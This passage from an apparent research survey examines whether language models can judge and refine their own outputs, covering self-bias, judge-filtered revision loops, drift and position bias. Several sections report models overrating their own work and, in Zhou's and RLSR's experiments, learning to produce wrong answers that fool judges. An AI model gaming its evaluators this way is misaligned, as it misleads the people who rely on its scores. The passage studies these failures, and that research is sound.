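Errors of −5 and +5 give a skewness of 0, because they balance. Errors of 0 and +10 give 0.5, and if every error is +10 the skewness is 1.

The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences for each language. Each model listed the errors in its own translation. The translation lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, to a minimum of −25. The model then rewrote the translation, for up to ten rounds. Xu and colleagues estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human reference, and rescaled its scores to match the range of human ratings.

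All six models overrated their own output, though GPT-4 and Gemini did so less than most of the others. Over ten rounds, the scores that GPT-4 and Gemini gave themselves rose while their BLEURT scores did not, so their bias grew. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to translate a sentence about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. Its translation described four rats that had developed diabetes. Two rewrites changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but still said the rats had diabetes. The human score stayed at about −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

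A graduate student also rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds, and found no measurable improvement for any model.

| Model | Bias at version 0 | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at version 0 | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

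Some of this growth would have occurred without any change in how the models judge. The loop accepted a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the current version, so the accepted score could only go up. If the scores were pure noise with a normal distribution, the best of eleven would still exceed the average by about 1.6 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues also tested selection without rewriting. LLaMA2-7B wrote up to 32 translations of each sentence and picked the one it scored highest. Its bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. Scoring the chosen version again would remove the bias that comes from noise, but not the bias that comes from a lasting preference for certain flaws.

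Refinement made the translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini more fluent and understandable, according to an automatic measure, but not more accurate. In a second task, the models had to write a text that included about 30 given words. GPT-3.5-Turbo used all the words in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. This was a real gain, but the model's own estimate rose much faster. Bias also increased over the rounds in the third task, which was solving mathematics problems.

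LLaMA2-70B's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters became more biased. External feedback helped more than model size. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's self-criticism with reports from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation and gives the place, type and severity of each error without correcting it. Translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini then improved over five rounds, as measured by BLEURT. A user who needs a translation has no reference, so the result shows only that these models could use good criticism if they had it. *RefineBench* (2025) found a similar contrast in newer models, which gained little or nothing from their own criticism but a great deal from explicit feedback.

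### Models that barely preferred their revisions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that models did not prefer their own revisions by a wide margin, which is evidence against the idea that they generally overrate them. They reran five tasks from *Self-Refine* and had the model that wrote the answers choose between each refined answer and the previous one. The last column converts each percentage into a gap in Bradley–Terry strength, to compare with the 0.4 in the worked example.

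| Task | Refined answer preferred | Implied gap in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 58.7% | 0.35 |
| Writing a sentence with given words | 54.7% | 0.19 |
| Making code more readable | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 52.4% | 0.10 |
| Inventing an acronym | 46.5% | −0.14 |

For acronyms, the models preferred the earlier version slightly more often than the refined one. When they scored the answers one at a time, they often gave refined acronyms and dialogue replies lower scores than the originals. A model that judges its own revisions therefore does not always score them higher. Xu and colleagues did see self-scores rise, but their loop discarded every revision that scored lower.

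These figures are no endorsement of the judges, though. A judge that barely distinguishes two versions cannot inflate a score much, but it cannot find an improvement either. The main experiment in the paper tested this ability directly. Fourteen models each wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. Jiang and colleagues compared the quality of the chosen answers with that of answers picked at random from the same set:

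$$\text{DG-Diff} = S_{\text{chosen}} - S_{\text{random}}$$

The models did significantly better than random choice in only 2 of 56 comparisons, across mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 93.6% to 94.3%, where there was little left to gain. LLaMA-2 7B did much worse than chance on trivia, falling from 37.1% to 20.2%.

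Jiang and colleagues also noticed that in the task with given words, each revision tended to extend the previous sentence, and the task score kept rising even when the model ignored the feedback. On sentiment reversal, where the preference for revisions was strongest, the rewrites became more and more positive. This looks like the beginning of the pattern in the worked example, where a trait that appeals to the judge grows with every round.

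### Tests on newer models

All the models in these three studies are now obsolete. No published study appears to have repeated Pan and colleagues' comparison with human raters using models from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* still relies on Xu and colleagues for the claim that self-bias grows. The closest recent experiments use answer keys or other models in place of human raters.

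*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest case of a score rising while quality stays the same, although Zhou trained the model instead of prompting it to revise its answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it to produce answers it would accept. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the inflation disappeared.

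Using a fresh judge did not help here. Gemma-3-12B, a model from another developer, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the training and 92% afterwards. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones still passed. The wrong answers had become more convincing, as in the Bradley–Terry example. In Pan and colleagues' study, five rounds of prompting did not have this effect on the offline judge, perhaps because training pushes answers much more strongly towards high scores. But Zhou also reports the pattern without training, when a judge picks the best of many sampled answers to programming and competition mathematics problems.

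Zhou's analysis also puts a limit on the damage. Let a be the writer's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1 - a)f - am \;\le\; 1 - a$$

Judges have little room to overrate strong models on questions those models can already answer. A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by up to 80 points if the model is right 20% of the time, but by at most 5 points if it is right 95% of the time. When Qwen models wrote out their reasoning and were right more than three-quarters of the time, the gap between judged and actual accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. This limit doesn't apply to essays, which have no accuracy rate.

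When the judge had to work out its own answer before assessing the one it was given, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers, down from 72%. Stronger judges may also be harder to fool. *RLSR* (2025) reports that models in training quickly learned to fool small judges but not GPT-4o.

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, compared the output of a prompting loop with an answer key. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML, critiqued the result and rewrote it seven times. On 476 financial tables, average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and more tables got worse (42%) than better (24%). On 272 tables from other documents, the average hardly changed. In some cases the model, acting as judge, flagged a section label that was already in the right place, then moved it when rewriting.

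Kim's result is evidence against unrestricted rewriting more than against judges, even though the decline looks like the effect of a mistake that the writer and judge share. The model damaged good tables whenever it had to rewrite them. On the 99 tables that Kim tested both ways, the decline was just as large when a general request to improve the table replaced the judge's criticism.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026). Seven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote small research projects, with code and a paper, and revised them twice. Each model also graded its own projects and the other models', using the current files, a rubric and a report on whether the code ran. The average score rose from 59% to 76%. When models other than the writer graded the final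 projects, the average was 73%, so the graders in the loop did not score very differently from the rest. This is what we would expect from Pan and colleagues' offline judge, since these graders also assessed each version without the earlier dialogue.

However, all the graders were language models, so they could miss the same faults. Alexander took one high-scoring project and planted seven faults in it, one at a time. Only simulated data, which gets a zero under the rubric, lowered the score substantially. Small gains are also weak evidence of improvement, because about half of the score changes in the third round were no larger than the differences between repeat scores of the same project by the same grader.

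Checking that the code runs and the paper renders does not require a model to judge the work. The share of projects that passed this check rose only from 73% to 79%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average score rose by 11 points over the three rounds, while the number of its projects that ran fell from 17 of 21 to 12.

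## The case for keeping a revision only when a judge prefers it

A judge can be too biased to measure whether revision improves answers and still be useful for filtering revisions. Suppose a model revises 100 answers, making 40 better and 60 worse, all by the same amount. The judge prefers the revision in 32 of the 40 better cases (80%) and 30 of the 60 worse ones (50%). Its 62% win rate makes revision look helpful when it does harm overall. But keeping only those 62 revisions gives a net gain of 2 improvements, while accepting all 100 gives a net loss of 20.

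More generally, let g be the share of revisions that are better and h the share that are worse. If the judge approves a share a of the better ones and a share b of the worse ones, then

$$\text{net gain} = ga - hb$$

Keeping every original answer gives a net gain of 0, so filtering helps only if a/b is larger than h/g. Accepting every revision gives g − h, which can be the best policy when the writing model is good. If 80 of the 100 revisions were better and 20 were worse, filtering with the same judge would give a net gain of 54, while accepting everything would give 60. A filter is therefore most useful when the writing model often makes its own answers worse.

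### Refine-n-Judge

Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, used a filter of this kind at Meta to produce training data for other models. One model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, fills every role:

1. The model criticizes and rewrites the current answer, as in *Self-Refine*.
2. Acting as judge, it scores the old and new answers on criteria such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. It adds up the scores and names the better answer.
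3. If the new answer wins, it becomes the current one and the loop starts again. If it loses, the loop stops and returns the current answer. The loop also stops after ten rounds.

The loop alternates which answer comes first, which prevents position bias from favouring revisions throughout a long chain. However, each decision still seems to rest on a single order, so the bias can decide a close comparison in favour of either answer.

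Cayir and colleagues also ran the loop without a judge, so that every rewrite replaced the previous answer. Version 5 beat version 2 in only 33% of comparisons, compared with 81% when the judge was used, and version 9 beat version 6 in only 40%. When answers from the two loops were compared directly, they were about even after one or two rounds, but the judged loop's win rate rose to as much as 72.5% in later rounds.

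GPT-4 was the default judge for these comparisons, and Cayir and colleagues report no human ratings. The decline without a filter is still fairly believable, because the unfiltered answers in their illustrated example kept getting longer, and a judge with a verbosity bias should have favoured the later versions. The 81% is weaker evidence because it excludes every question on which the loop stopped before version 5, which a filtered chain reaches only if the judge has approved five revisions in a row.

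The judge was also least reliable when deciding whether to stop. It compared each pair of successive versions ten more times, with the positions randomized. It chose version 1 over version 0 every time, but its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80% within four refinements. It chose almost at random between the final answer and the revision it had rejected.

If the remaining revisions are neither better nor worse than the current answer, stopping at random does little harm. A judge that accepts or rejects each revision with equal probability will accept one more on average before it stops. But a single rejection ends the loop, so stopping at random can also prevent a real improvement.

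### Autoreason

Autoreason, a method published by SHL0MS and Hermes Agent in April 2026, compares the current version with two alternatives in each pass. SHL0MS is a pseudonym, and the code is in a repository belonging to Nous Research, a developer of open models. A critic first lists problems in the current version without suggesting fixes, and an author revises the version to address them. Another writer then receives both versions under random labels and combines the best parts of each. The three judges choose among the three versions by Borda count, with ties going to the current version. The loop ends when the current version wins twice in a row.

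Every role is a fresh call to a model, with no record of earlier passes. Pan and colleagues' offline judge, whose scores stayed close to human ratings, was also not given the earlier dialogue.

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent chose the two-win rule after examining 17 runs. Stopping after one win was premature in 94% of cases, because a later pass replaced the winner. The two-win rule ended every run, after 3.9 passes on average. A three-win rule left 24% of the runs unfinished and doubled the cost.

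They compared the method with four plain ways of refining a document, each of which accepted every rewrite for 15 passes:

- minimal editing, with an instruction to preserve what works
- a bare request to improve the document
- a harsh critic that rewrites whatever it finds weak
- critique and revision in separate steps, which is closest to *Self-Refine*

### A clean sweep with a weak writer

The best results came when Claude Haiku 3.5, an older small model from Anthropic, was the writer. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, judged the candidates inside the loop. Seven Sonnet 4 judges then ranked the six final documents without knowing which method had produced each one. A first place earned 6 points, so the highest possible score was 42.

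| Method | Startup pitch | Policy memo | Marketing plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoreason | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42.0 |
| Unrefined answer | 35 | 31 | 35 | 33.7 |
| Minimal editing | 17 | 32 | 24 | 24.3 |
| Critique and revision | 18 | 12 | 19 | 16.3 |
| Harsh critic | 18 | 14 | 14 | 15.3 |
| "Improve this document" | 17 | 16 | 13 | 15.3 |

Every judge ranked Autoreason first on every task. On average, all four plain methods scored below the unrefined answer, though minimal editing beat it by one point on the policy memo. A filter should help most in cases like this, where revision usually makes the answer worse.

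Haiku did so mainly by deleting text. Minimal editing cut the marketing plan from 205 words to 78, and the harsh critic cut the pitch from 345 to 102. Autoreason's documents all grew, with the marketing plan going from 205 words to 388. The sweep could therefore reflect a preference for length as well as quality. The final judges were also the same model as the loop's judges, so they were likely to approve of what those judges had selected.

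Autoreason averaged 20.7 points out of 28 with Haiku as its own judge and 23.0 with Sonnet judges, while the unrefined answer averaged 18.3. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent conclude that even a weak judge helps somewhat. But the Haiku-judged version's lead over the unrefined answer came entirely from the marketing plan. It tied with the unrefined answer on the policy memo and lost to it on the pitch.

A user who has access to Sonnet as a judge could also have it write the answer. In a further comparison, a single Sonnet answer averaged 29.0 points out of 35, while Haiku with Autoreason averaged 22.3. Choosing the best of six Haiku answers gave a score of 13.7, so the gain from Autoreason did not come just from having several candidates.

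### The reversal with a stronger writer

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest writer in the main experiments, Autoreason scored 7 out of 35 on an open-ended task, designing a notification system. This was the lowest possible score, meaning all seven judges ranked it last. Critique and revision scored 31, and simply asking the model to improve its answer scored 30. Autoreason's loop ran for 50 passes without stopping. The current version won only six of those passes, while the combined version won more than 30.

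The result changed when the task came with fixed facts and a word limit:

| Task | Autoreason | "Improve this document" | Minimal editing | Harsh critic | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, 500 words | 30 | 27 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Incident report, 600 words | 26 | 28 | 30 | 9 | 12 |
| Policy memo, 500 words | 31 | 26 | 27 | 7 | 14 |

Autoreason came first on two of the three tasks and third on the incident report, which had one obvious structure and where leaving the text alone worked well. Some of its advantage came from rivals exceeding the word limits. The harsh critic and critique-and-revision produced between 1,467 and 2,773 words on the incident report and the memo. Autoreason also went over, but by less, with 632 words for the 500-word pitch. Its leads over minimal editing and the bare request were much smaller.

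SHL0MS and Hermes Agent attribute the pattern to the gap between how well a model writes and how well it judges its own work. Haiku 3.5 could produce good alternatives but couldn't choose among them, so outside judges helped, while Sonnet 4.6 could choose well enough without them. This agrees with the arithmetic at the start of the section, in which a filter helps a poor writer and can limit a good one. This gap does not explain why the filter finished so far behind on the open-ended task, since rejecting a few good revisions should lose only part of the gain.

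### The test at matched length

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent checked for verbosity bias on one task, a marketing strategy written by Sonnet 4. They cut the documents to the median length of 1,465 words. Seven judges then compared Autoreason's version with each of the others.

| Opponent | Votes for Autoreason | Votes for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh critic | 7 | 0 |
| "Improve this document" | 7 | 0 |
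| Critique and revision | 7 | 0 |
| Minimal editing | 1 | 6 |

Autoreason won 22 of the 28 votes, although the paper's summary gives the total as 21. The three unanimous results suggest that length alone does not explain its lead over the more aggressive methods. At full length, every judge had also ranked Autoreason above minimal editing and first overall on this task, but once the documents were cut, six of the seven judges preferred the minimally edited version.

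Cutting text is a crude way to control for length, because a document that loses its last section may look unfinished, while one already below the limit is unchanged. The test therefore probably penalizes long documents too much, and it covers only one task.

Another comparison on the same task gave critique-and-revision about as many model calls as Autoreason by running it for 90 passes instead of 15. Out of 21 points, critique-and-revision scored 16 after 15 passes and 11 after 90, while Autoreason scored 15. The filter kept the extra computation from harming the document, but the result was no better than what critique-and-revision had produced in 15 passes.

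### Code, and the missing human ratings

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent also tested Autoreason on about 150 programming problems. The writer could see the results of some tests during revision, and hidden tests decided the final score. The table shows the share of problems solved on the hidden tests.

| Writer | Autoreason | Critique and revision | No revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 35% | 38% |
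| Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 74% | 73% |

Most of these differences are not statistically significant. For Sonnet 4.6, the p-value for Autoreason against no revision is 0.21, so chance could easily produce a gap that large. In the one clear result, Autoreason solved 33 of the 53 problems that Sonnet 4 had failed at first, while repeated fresh attempts solved 23 (p = 0.041).

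Even that result is little evidence for or against filtering by a judge, because the programming version of Autoreason had no panel of judges. The model analysed why it had failed, then revised its code four times with access to the test results. Its advantage came from the analysis and the external feedback.

All the writing results come from language model judges. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent acknowledge that they had not yet run a blinded human evaluation. Their repository includes materials for one, with documents from five tasks and three methods labeled with random codes, but they do not appear to have published any human ratings. The 42/42 sweep shows that Sonnet 4 strongly preferred the filtered documents, but whether people would prefer them is unknown.

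### Filters under independent scoring

JETTS, the benchmark in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (April 2025), is a harder test because programs rather than judges score most of the answers. The programs check mathematical results, run code, and test whether answers follow instructions, such as using a required format. GPT models grade the answers in only two of the eight datasets.

The writer first produces one answer. A judge criticizes it and the writer revises it, for up to nine rounds. The judge then picks the best of all the versions. JETTS compares the chosen version with the first answer, and also with the answer the same judge would pick from ten separate attempts. If p is the average score under each method, the result is the smaller of two ratios:

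$$\delta = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{first}}},\ \frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{best of ten}}}\right)$$

A value above 1 means that refinement beat both alternatives. The six judges that could write critiques all averaged below 1, from 0.941 to 0.996. Refinement sometimes beat the first answer and sometimes beat the answer chosen from ten, but never both by a meaningful amount. By contrast, in earlier work by Cayir and colleagues, GPT-4 as the grader preferred refined answers to the best of ten attempts 98.4% of the time. The tasks and judges differed, so the independent scoring may not be the only reason for the different results.

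A review of more than 100 refinements found that, in their critiques, some judges gave high marks to incorrect answers because they were easy to follow. Others criticized the style of correct answers until the writer changed something substantive. Llama 3.1 8B revised the most, but the judges most often chose its original answer as the final version.

JETTS is stronger evidence against the judges' critiques than against filtering. Picking the best version consistently beat taking the last one, as the case for filtering predicts, but only slightly. The judges were also specialized models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the writers were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and older models.

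More recent work shows that a judge's feedback can help if the judge has the grading rubric. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave judges the rubric for medical and scientific questions. One round of feedback raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. A different model graded the answers, but it also used a rubric, and feedback from a judge that has the rubric is external feedback.

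Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied a judge that could not see the task. They used a program to check answers against a list of explicit constraints. The answers met 84% of the constraints at the start and 70% after revision on the judge's feedback, with further losses in each round. An instruction to revise, with no feedback, raised the figure to 87%. Compliance fell nearly as much when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints. A filter that keeps a revision only when a judge prefers it could not have caught these errors if its judge could not see the constraints either.

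### Two direct tests of the filter

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the decision to keep or reject a revision with newer models in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*. The writer produced a draft and one revision, and each method kept the revision only if its own judge scored it high enough. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, then compared the kept answer to one written without feedback, so a 50% win rate means parity.

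When an ordinary judge decided which revisions to keep, the resulting answers won 47.97% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B as the writer and 46.89% with Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the loss came from one benchmark of long conversations, where the win rates were 38.87% and 36.33%. Without that benchmark, the averages would be about 49.8% and 49.0%, so the filter made little difference elsewhere. On tasks with checkable answers, it lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 36.06% to 35.15%.

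The researchers had more success when they tested judges before using them. They damaged one property of an answer at a time, for example by deleting required content or adding an unsupported claim. For each kind of damage, they measured how often each candidate judge scored the intact answer higher. They then chose the judge that did best on its weakest kind of damage. A judge that was excellent at spotting irrelevant material but missed deleted content would fail this test, even with a high average.

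The chosen judge scored answers on explicit criteria, and the system updated the judge during the run. When the system kept only the revisions the judge preferred, answers won 59.00% and 57.19% of comparisons, and the average on checkable tasks rose to 38.48%. In one analysis, an updated judge accepted only 94 of 360 revisions. Outside judgments favoured the revision in 73 of those 94 cases and the draft in 7, with 14 ties.

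These results don't fully isolate the filter's effect. The chosen judge also wrote the feedback for each revision, and the system stored lessons from accepted revisions for later tasks, so a mistaken acceptance could harm later answers too. A language model also made the comparisons on the open-ended tasks. Still, the drop on checkable tasks shows that adding a judge to a loop does not guarantee protection against worse answers.

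The cleanest objective evidence for filtering comes from formal mathematics. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, had models write proofs in Lean, where a program called a compiler can check every step. When a proof failed, a model used the compiler's error messages to revise it. A judge saw the original and revised proofs with their errors, and chose the one it judged more likely to lead to a complete proof. Only the compiler could accept a proof, so the judge's opinion could not inflate the final score.

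The system proved 59.28% of the theorems with the judge and 57.16% when a random choice replaced it. Based on the percentages, there were about 330 theorems, so the judge added only six or seven proofs. It also reduced the number of proofs the main model wrote or revised per theorem from 10.1 to 6.5.

Even in the runs that ended in a proof, the judge rejected about half of the revisions. In 39.5% of the successes that followed a comparison, the judge had kept the older attempt in the last comparison. Liu and colleagues conclude that preserving a promising attempt matters as much as producing new ones. The compiler's errors showed their judge where each attempt failed, which is help that a judge of essays doesn't have.

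### Why filtered answers can still drift

Even if every choice is defensible, filtering revisions this way can end with an answer worse than the original, because each revision is compared only with the version it would replace. Suppose a judge scores three qualities and prefers the version that is better on most of them.

| Version | Clarity | Detail | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
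| R1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| R2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| R3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

R1 beats R0 on detail and accuracy, R2 beats R1 on clarity and detail, and R3 beats R2 on clarity and accuracy. The filter reasonably accepts all three revisions, yet R3 is worse than R0 on detail, accuracy and clarity. Three judges who each cared about one quality and voted would produce the same chain.

A judge that added up the scores would have rejected all three revisions. If a judge always compared answers by one fixed scoring rule, no version it accepted could score below the original. This isn't guaranteed with real judges, because they may give more weight to whatever differs most between the two answers, and that changes from pass to pass.

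In one of SHL0MS and Hermes Agent's runs, the current version had won twice in a row by pass 15, but they let the loop continue, and the judges kept accepting changes. When seven judges later compared the versions from passes 15 and 25, six preferred the one from pass 15.

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent also blame drift for the last-place finish with Sonnet 4.6. They added a second judge to check whether each verdict reflected quality or just length and detail. The second judge consistently preferred the combined version too, so they concluded that the individual choices were right but the overall trajectory was wrong. However, the second judge may have shared the first one's bias. Comparing the version from pass 50 with the first draft would be a more direct test.

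The 1.1% rate of circular preferences in Autoreason covers only the three closely related candidates within a single pass, so drift across passes is still possible. The chain in the table also has no cycle between neighbouring versions, and the problem appears only when R3 is compared with R0.

Ordinary errors add to the drift because an accepted revision becomes the starting point for the next. If a filter has a 10% chance of accepting a harmful revision at each pass, the chance of at least one such mistake in 15 passes is 79%. A later revision may repair the damage, but the loop doesn't guarantee it.

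*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that rewrite their own instructions. The usual filter keeps any edit that raises the average score on a set of test tasks, but such an edit can still break tasks that used to work. The more edits an agent tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. The paper proposes a filter that compares results task by task and accepts an edit only if its gains outweigh its losses by a statistically reliable margin. On one mathematics benchmark, the regression rate fell from 36.5% to 0%, and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78.

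A stricter filter did not fix Autoreason's poor results on the open-ended task. When SHL0MS and Hermes Agent required a new version to win by at least two Borda points, the loop stopped after 15 passes instead of running to 50, but its document still ranked below three of the four plain methods. Fixed facts and a word limit worked better, probably because they gave the text fewer ways to grow.

Another remedy is to compare each candidate with the original as well as with the current version. This takes two extra calls if the judge sees both orders. In the example above, this check would have stopped the chain at R2, which loses to R0 on clarity and accuracy.

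## Does the order of presentation decide close comparisons?

A filter that shows the judge each pair of answers in only one order can accept or reject a revision because of its position in the prompt. Researchers measure this position bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders. The verdict is consistent if the same answer wins both times. If whichever answer is shown first wins both times, the judge has favoured the first position.

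The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, or 1 minus the robustness rate. The direction of the changes also matters, because a judge that flips on 20% of pairs, always towards the first position, is biased, while one that flips towards each position equally often may only be noisy.

### The first measurements

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% (66 of 80) when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Both judges had instructions not to let the order affect them.

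Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test the same year, in which GPT-3.5 wrote both answers to each question. The rows for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 don't quite add up to 100% because some of their replies had the wrong format.

| Judge | Same answer won both times | Favoured first position | Favoured second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
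| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Some of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, and it then favoured the second position more often than the first. Consistency also varied by type of question. It was 86% on mathematics and coding, but only 42% on writing and 36% on humanities. These low figures are a problem for refinement loops, which depend most on their judge when the answers are essays.

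### Close answers are the most exposed

Both studies found that order mattered much less when one answer was clearly better. In Wang and colleagues' data, swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of pairs between Vicuna and ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% of pairs between Vicuna and the weaker Alpaca-13B. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were close in strength, and on 98.8% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

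In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on a larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 100,000 verdicts. They used MT-Bench, where they paired answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's, and DevBench, a set of software design tasks. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent judges on MT-Bench, giving the same verdict in both orders for 82% of comparisons. The direction of the bias varied even for a single judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the second on DevBench.

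The quality gap between the answers was one of the strongest predictors of consistency, while the length of the answers hardly mattered. Shi and colleagues estimated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. For n pairs, let C_w be the number that a model won in both orders, C_t the number of consistent ties and C_i the number of inconsistent verdicts. The gap is the distance of the model's win rate from one half:

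$$\delta = \left|\frac{C_w + \tfrac{1}{2}(C_t + C_i)}{n} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Inconsistent verdicts count as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards one half, so part of the link between the gap and consistency is built into the measure. If a judge is consistent on a share c of the pairs, the gap cannot exceed c/2. A gap of 0.4 therefore guarantees at least 80% consistency, however poor the judge. The low consistency at small gaps is still a real finding, because two equally good models could each win half the questions with perfectly consistent verdicts. The comparisons with Alpaca and LLaMA support the same conclusion, and they rely on models already known to be weak.

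Successive versions of an answer are usually close in quality, and position bias affects close comparisons the most. As a simple model, suppose the better answer leads by d on the Bradley–Terry scale, and coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. The judge then chooses the better answer with log-odds d + 1 when it comes first and d − 1 when it comes second.

| | Small lead, d = 0.2 | Large lead, d = 2 |
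|---|---|---|
| Win rate without position bias | 55% | 88% |
| Win rate when the better answer comes first | 77% | 95% |
| Win rate when the better answer comes second | 31% | 73% |
| Verdict flips on swapping | 60% | 29% |
| Win rate averaged over both orders | 54% | 84% |
| Win rate among consistent verdicts only | 60% | 98% |

An answer with a lead of 2 usually wins from either position, but one with a lead of 0.2 usually wins if it comes first and loses if it comes second. If a filter judges in only one order, moving a slightly better revision from the second position to the first raises its chance of acceptance by 46 percentage points. Replacing it with a slightly worse revision (d = −0.2) in the same position lowers that chance by only about 8 points.

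Most of the flips in this model come from the judge's randomness. An unbiased judge with the same randomness would still flip on about 50% of pairs at d = 0.2 and 21% at d = 2. Real judges are often less random. The best judges in Shi and colleagues' study gave their most common verdict more than 95% of the time when given the same prompt repeatedly. A judge with the same bias and no randomness would flip on every pair with a lead below 1 and on none above it, so the contrast between close and unequal answers would be even sharper.

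### Lists of three or more versions

Adding candidates to the prompt makes a consistent choice harder. Shi and colleagues gave four judges three answers at a time and asked for the best. They presented each set in three orders, so that each answer appeared once in each position, and counted a choice as consistent only if the same answer won in all three orders.

| Judge | Consistent with two answers | Consistent with three |
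|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 34% |

The three-answer test is stricter, which explains some of the drop. Ignoring ties, a judge that chose at random would pass the two-answer test half the time and the three-answer test one time in nine. GPT-4o's small decline therefore doesn't indicate a stronger bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall from 70% to 34% looks more serious.

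*Found in the Middle*, a 2023 paper on ranking with language models, proposes shuffling the list several times and combining the results. *Found in the Middle* (2023) calls the method permutation self-consistency:

1. Shuffle the versions and ask the judge for a full ranking.
2. Repeat with new random orders.
3. For each possible final ranking, count the pairs that it puts in the opposite order from each of the judge's rankings. This count is the Kendall tau distance.
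4. Choose the ranking with the smallest total distance.

Suppose five shuffles produce the ranking (R2, R1, R0) twice, and (R1, R2, R0), (R2, R0, R1) and (R0, R2, R1) once each. The ranking (R2, R1, R0) is at distance 0 from the first two, 1 from the next two and 2 from the last. Its total distance of 4 is the lowest, so it is the final ranking. Six versions have only 720 possible rankings, so a computer can check them all instantly.

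This rule also avoids the weakness of the Borda count described earlier, where adding R3, a near-copy of R2, made R1 lose. Three of the five judges still rank R1 above both R2 and R3, so the ranking with the smallest total distance puts R1 first.

Random shuffles are safer than rotating the list. If six drafts start in the order R0 to R5 and each rotation moves the first draft to the end, every draft appears once in every position, but R1 still comes before R2 in five of the six prompts. The same is true of every neighbouring pair, and neighbouring drafts are the hardest to separate. Running each rotation backwards as well fixes this, but takes 12 calls instead of six.

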